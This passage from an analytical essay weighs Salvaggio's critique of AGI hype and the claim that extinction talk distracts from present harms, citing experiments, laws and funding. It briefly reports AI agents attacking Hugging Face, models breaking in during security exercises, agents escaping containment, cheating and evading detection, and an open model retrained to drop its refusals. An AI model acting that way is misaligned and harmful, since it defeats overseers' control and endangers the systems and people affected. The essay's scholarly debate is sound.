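Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, one of the organisers of a "hype studies" conference that Salvaggio promotes in the essay, gives a more detailed account of the investors. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises so grand and distant that nobody can check them now. Venture capitalists fund companies with no immediate profits, so they need a story about the far future. A vague technology suits them because its promoters can change the promise after a disappointment, which a company that promised a specific product such as insulin could not do. Some AGI promises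 do have dates. In January 2025, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank announced the Stargate data-centre project at the White House and told Donald Trump to expect AGI within his term. But without an agreed definition of AGI, it would be hard to tell whether that deadline had been met.

Salvaggio accuses Senator Chuck Schumer of promoting AI hype through "flimsy" rules that exploit the fear of China building AI first. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that promises of AGI also helped motivate a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives included in a funding bill.

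Salvaggio's idea that hype replaces lost faith in democracy has the least evidence. He supports it with a plausible description of a mood and a coincidence of dates. The position paper mentions an earlier bubble, when the AI industry committed fully to expert systems, programs that followed handwritten rules. That boom came in the 1980s, well before the pandemic or ChatGPT. Fatigue with democracy may help to explain why politicians now share investors' enthusiasm, but AI hype has arisen without it before.

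### Better definitions

One response to a bad definition of AGI is to propose a better one, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss as the "alternative view". Their main example is a 2023 proposal by Morris and others to grade AI systems by how well they perform and on how wide a range of tasks, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, takes a similar approach. It agrees that AGI has become "a term of hype" and that businesses lower the bar so they can say they are close. It proposes a fixed test, which a computer passes if it can carry out a remote worker's tasks as well as a skilled human.

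The paper gives three reasons for rejecting this approach. First, people usually want AGI as a goal because they want one grand vision for the whole field, which conflicts with pluralism. Second, the words "intelligence" and "general" have such strong associations that, however careful researchers are, interested parties will keep projecting utopias and dystopias onto them to support demands for money and power. Third, grand unifying stories tend to blur hype and reality, so if the field must have a single goal, it should be to support and benefit people.

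The second reason is the best, since a careful definition in a research paper has little effect on press releases. The third conflicts with the demand for specificity. "Benefiting human beings" is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI already promises in its charter to benefit all of humanity. The authors suggest that democratic procedures could settle what counts as a benefit, but then similar procedures could settle what counts as AGI. They admit they cannot rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps.

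A vague term can also name a real trend. Nobody can say exactly when a child becomes an adult, but children grow, and parents have to plan for that without a precise definition. Amodei's essay avoids the term "AGI" but still makes the forecast. He listed what he meant, including proving unsolved theorems, working unsupervised for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies, and wrote that it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. The list made his forecast easier to check but no less ambitious. Salvaggio's criticism of the term does not apply to this forecast, and only evidence about what the systems can do will settle whether Amodei was right.

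Salvaggio can reply that the careful version seldom reaches ministers. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author of the paper, predicted on Hendrix's podcast that organisations would soon declare AGI achieved, if only because of the money already spent on it, and then try to sell it.

### Profit and truth

A belief can be true even if someone profits from it, as drug companies do from the belief that antibiotics cure infections. Salvaggio mostly avoids assuming otherwise. He told Hendrix that AGI works as a form of faith whether people believe in it or merely use it, so his argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. Still, a seller's interest is a good reason to want evidence from somebody else. Amodei accepts a similar point when he explains that Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI partly to avoid sounding like a propagandist.

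Critics have interests too. If funders took the position paper's advice and spread computing power across more projects and disciplines, many researchers like its authors would benefit, though that is no reason to reject the advice.

### Other critics of AGI hype

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender reach many of the same conclusions as Salvaggio. They call AGI a "vague signifier" and a way for tech moguls to avoid accountability, and they tell readers to ask which social problems its promoters want to conceal. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also says the promise of imminent AGI skews debates about the effects of AI. Salvaggio differs from Hanna and Bender mainly in tone. They describe a fringe awaiting a "robot god", while he has attended the conferences and says he met sincere professionals there who use misleading vocabulary.

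In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer say they think this style of criticism has the wrong target. They define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something it can't. They agree that there is plenty of it, but argue that hardly any problem would go away if it vanished. The US State Department has used AI to scan social media and cancel visas. The system will flag the wrong people, but that doesn't hurt a government that wants more deportations and less dissent, because unpredictable errors frighten everyone. Employers don't need AI to match their workers either. Cheap furniture took over much of the market without being as good as what it replaced, and Blix and Glimmer expect cheap, mediocre AI work to push down wages in the same way.

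Much of this is compatible with Salvaggio's view. He too treats AI as a political project, and in *Future Fatigue* he criticises people who expect a market crash to solve the problem, since the ideology could outlast the investments. He also has a partial answer on wages. Threatening to replace workers is more effective if they believe the threat, so showing them what the machines can't do could help them negotiate. But this helps only while there are important things the machines can't do. If the models keep improving, Blix and Glimmer's warning about wages becomes stronger than it is now, and the charge of hype becomes harder to support.

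## Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms

Salvaggio's last two premises are that doom narratives repeat the industry's exaggerations and that they draw attention away from present harms such as biased decisions and surveillance. He argues this most fully in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, an October 2025 essay in which he compares going to an AGI conference with attending a service of someone else's faith.

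### The case against risk language

Salvaggio objects to words like "scheming" because he thinks they strengthen people's trust in the machine's power and usefulness. That is plausible, but people who think a system is scheming may consider it more capable and still give it less access, as an employer might with a scheming clerk. Salvaggio offers no evidence about which reaction is more common among people who buy or regulate AI.

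He also writes that "one of the biggest risks of AGI stems from believing in it". If people keep hearing that chatbots are a few years from superhuman intellect, they may assume today's versions are robust enough for limited use in places where they aren't. They may then follow a machine's instructions or give it authority it should not have.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that belief in superintelligence does its damage through the people who build AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Newport blames the company's desperation to do well on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. He compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway and hoping one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation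 contest. His argument rests on a real incident, but he infers the motive partly from unnamed contacts and concedes that OpenAI's interest in selling shares may have played a part.

According to Salvaggio, sceptics in policy meetings apologise for sounding like sceptics and gain credibility by doing so. People who disagree about AGI need shared terms, and officials have little time, so everyone settles on "safety" and "responsibility", which offend nobody. Participants treat questions about corporate power as political and therefore unhelpful. They end up discussing what goals a model might adopt and overlook the company that chose the model's goals and training data.

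In his 2024 essay on AI myths, Salvaggio had also suggested that doomsday fears encourage "limits to competition" in the name of safety. He did not say who would benefit, but the usual worry is that established companies can afford to comply with rules that would put a newcomer out of business.

### The Corvair and the black box

Salvaggio prefers to compare AI to the Chevrolet Corvair, an American car of the 1960s. The campaigner Ralph Nader attacked its handling in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and the next year Congress passed a law allowing the federal government to set safety standards for cars. Salvaggio complains that AI companies follow the software industry's customs and increasingly expect users to work out whether a product is safe enough for their purposes. He wants the engineers to be responsible for that, as car makers are.

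His other demand is for transparency, which Salvaggio distinguishes from interpretability in *The Black Box Myth*. Interpretability research investigates what nobody yet knows about how a model works internally, while transparency means disclosing what the company already knows. This includes the hidden instructions that steer a model, its training data, the criteria for assessing that data, and the company's rules for altering a user's prompt before it reaches the model or the model's answer before it reaches the user. He points out that earlier campaigners against "black boxes" cared little about the mathematics and wanted to know, for example, what banks were using to automate loan decisions.

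This is one of his best arguments, because a company could publish its hidden instructions without any scientific breakthrough. Talk of mysterious machines can make a refusal to publish look like an inability to explain. But disclosure has limits. Anthropic had all this information about its own models and still could not find a single root cause for their break-ins during security exercises. A rejected loan applicant may need transparency more than interpretability, but someone predicting what a new model will do with a company's passwords needs both.

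### Public attention

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out a formal version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Supporters of the argument say it does so by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turning companies and politicians towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for most of these claims. For instance, the success of ChatGPT explains the investment boom more simply than fear of extinction does.

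The paper acknowledges some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up the training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider useless. One of its authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, so the paper is not from a neutral source.

"Distraction" could mean that the public worries less about present harms, that politicians do less about them, or that researchers get less money to study them. Only the effect on public worry has been tested directly in experiments. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

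Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would see different content in the same tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter.

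The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which gives some support to Salvaggio's claim that doom narratives make AI sound powerful. But the headlines did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third. The 0.12 rise was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third experiment, participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

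One result weakly supports Salvaggio's view. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Reading about extinction for a few minutes does not seem to make people less concerned about bias. But participants could give every risk a high rating, whereas editors and ministers have limited space and time and must choose which risks to address. The participants were also volunteers from a survey website, and reading five headlines is a poor substitute for seeing them over several years. Emma Hoes worded the finding carefully in the University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term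 risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Campaigners may have their own reasons to keep talking about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), of the Seismic Foundation and other organisations that want effective AI governance, concluded that messages about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. People became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. Salvaggio believes, however, that the extinction story has been much more persuasive to lawmakers and journalists than his own, because decades of science fiction prepared people for it.

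### Laws

Lawmakers have acted on both present harms and catastrophic risks. Six days before Salvaggio's essay came out, Tech Policy Press published a guide to SB 53, a new California law on catastrophic risk. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing such risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Fear of catastrophe therefore led to binding disclosure requirements, although they do not cover most of what Salvaggio wants companies to disclose.

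California's record in 2024 was roughly the reverse of what one would expect if talk of catastrophe drew attention from present harms. The state passed a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. As Swoboda and colleagues note, Governor Gavin Newsom also signed several bills on deepfakes that year and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

SB 53 is also a poor example of a limit on competition, since its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Salvaggio's doubts about scaling are a better criticism of the law, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. A rule based on the assumption that danger grows with computation can miss a strong model trained with less.

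In Europe, a ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Only a day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

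The amendment that introduced this ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties address the harms Salvaggio writes about most, so the delay is a setback for his side. But the Commission proposed it to reduce the burden on business, out of concern for competitiveness, and fear of extinction played no part.

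This evidence counts against the stronger claim that talk of catastrophe leaves politicians unable to deal with anything else, but it does not show what legislatures would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Research money

Funding figures are scattered. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now warns of human extinction, founded the non-profit LawZero to build safer AI. It launched with $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy (Fortune, 2025). In October 2026, Bengio wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to the work.

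Groups that study present harms receive far smaller sums, but they continued to receive funding after extinction became front-page news in the spring of 2023. That August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years.

These figures don't show whether either cause took money from the other. Canada and Germany might otherwise have spent the $200 million on research into biased software, or on something unrelated, such as roads. A proper test would compare the same funders' grants before and after they took up extinction risk to see which ones they cut. Neither side cites such a study, so this version of the distraction claim remains untested.

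### Catastrophe without a rogue machine

Much of Salvaggio's criticism targets the idea of a machine with a will of its own. The scientist Michael Nielsen thinks many people reject existential risk because they find this idea implausible, and that they are mistaken to do so. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the danger lies in the power a superhuman system would confer, whether people or the machine itself wielded it.

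Nielsen's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s and made sarin, a nerve gas. He imagines such a group asking a superhuman AI to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola, and to help them make it. An AI that obeyed such a group would be as dangerous as one that rebelled. Companies can train their models to refuse such requests, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that for a few hundred dollars he could retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

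Salvaggio's complaints about "scheming" don't apply to Nielsen's argument, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the machine has a mind. Salvaggio's doubts about AI's abilities do apply, because Nielsen assumes a system that can outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and doesn't try to show that one is coming. Nielsen also admits that the field is still reasoning from toy models and that much of the writing on the subject is bombastic or alarmist.

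The Corvair illustrates what Nielsen calls a just-in-time approach to safety, in which society allows an invention and fixes problems as they appear. He grants that this has worked for thousands of inventions and will work for AI in the short term. But it depends on surviving the early accidents. Nader could campaign against the Corvair because its crashes left most Americans unharmed. Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence. How far the comparison holds for AI therefore depends on how bad the worst accident could be, which in turn depends on what the systems will be able to do.

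Swoboda and colleagues also examine the argument, close to Salvaggio's view, that AI becomes dangerous through human failings such as carelessness and believing the hype. On this view, correcting those failings would make special work on AI takeover unnecessary. They agree that correcting them would prevent many serious harms, but reply that identifying the most important failings may require studying the extreme scenarios.

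Nielsen does offer Salvaggio a better account of how companies benefit from fear of rogue AI. Early alignment research produced reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. This made ChatGPT polite enough for the mass market, and its success helped start the current race. Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have thereby made a catastrophe more likely, though he hopes he is wrong. If he is right, the companies gained more from the researchers' work than from their warnings.

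### Who gains from the warnings

Critics also accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as incumbents, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Jacob Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's warnings about AI are hard for these critics to explain as advertising. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that "this is not a marketing stunt". He had been there for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still has a financial stake in the industry through his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, publicly agreed with him and added that the company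 did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Others have used their warnings to criticize the companies. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that competition pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety, and that he is joining METR, the independent evaluator. In an open letter, Bengio asks safety-minded researchers to consider leaving the leading companies. He names shareholders and the profit motive among the pressures on the companies' chief executives, and says those executives have not acted as if they believe they have a choice. He also invites the researchers to join groups such as LawZero, so he has something to gain from the appeal, though the gain is not a higher share price.

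Bengio uses the kind of language that Salvaggio dislikes. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he described AI agents that escaped containment, cheated and tried to evade detection. He then accused AI companies of admitting that their products pose catastrophic risks while offering no convincing technical solutions. Salvaggio may be right that this vocabulary lets people avoid the subject of corporate power, but Bengio's speech shows that people can use it and still criticize the companies.

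The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, doubts that outsiders can tell which warnings are sincere. His article *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* discusses Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had announced but not released to the public because of the risk to cybersecurity. Marcus guesses that the model is less dangerous than it sounds, but praises Anthropic's restraint. He quotes a friend who thought it "impossible to disentangle real concerns from fear mongering" used as marketing. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he is sincere, but they don't show whether he is right.

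### Measures both sides could support

Marcus's friend concluded that governments should oversee the companies because outsiders can't check what they say. Salvaggio could agree without believing in AGI. He complains that the AI field treats outside review of companies' claims as optional, and an independent audit would make it compulsory. An auditor with access to a model, its training data and its hidden instructions could test both whether it helps people make weapons and whether it rejects job applicants because of their names.

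The two sides are also close on disclosing accidents. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported that Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 400 other scientists called in October 2026 for companies to make AI security breaches public. A car-safety campaigner would also ask for companies to publish accident reports. Salvaggio would want the reports to cover wrongful loan refusals as well as hacking.

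Salvaggio and Bengio would find it harder to agree on how auditors should divide their time. Auditors have limited hours, and someone would have to decide how many to spend on biased hiring software and how many on engineered viruses. If fear of catastrophe does draw attention from present harms, the effect should appear in records of those hours, which anyone could count.
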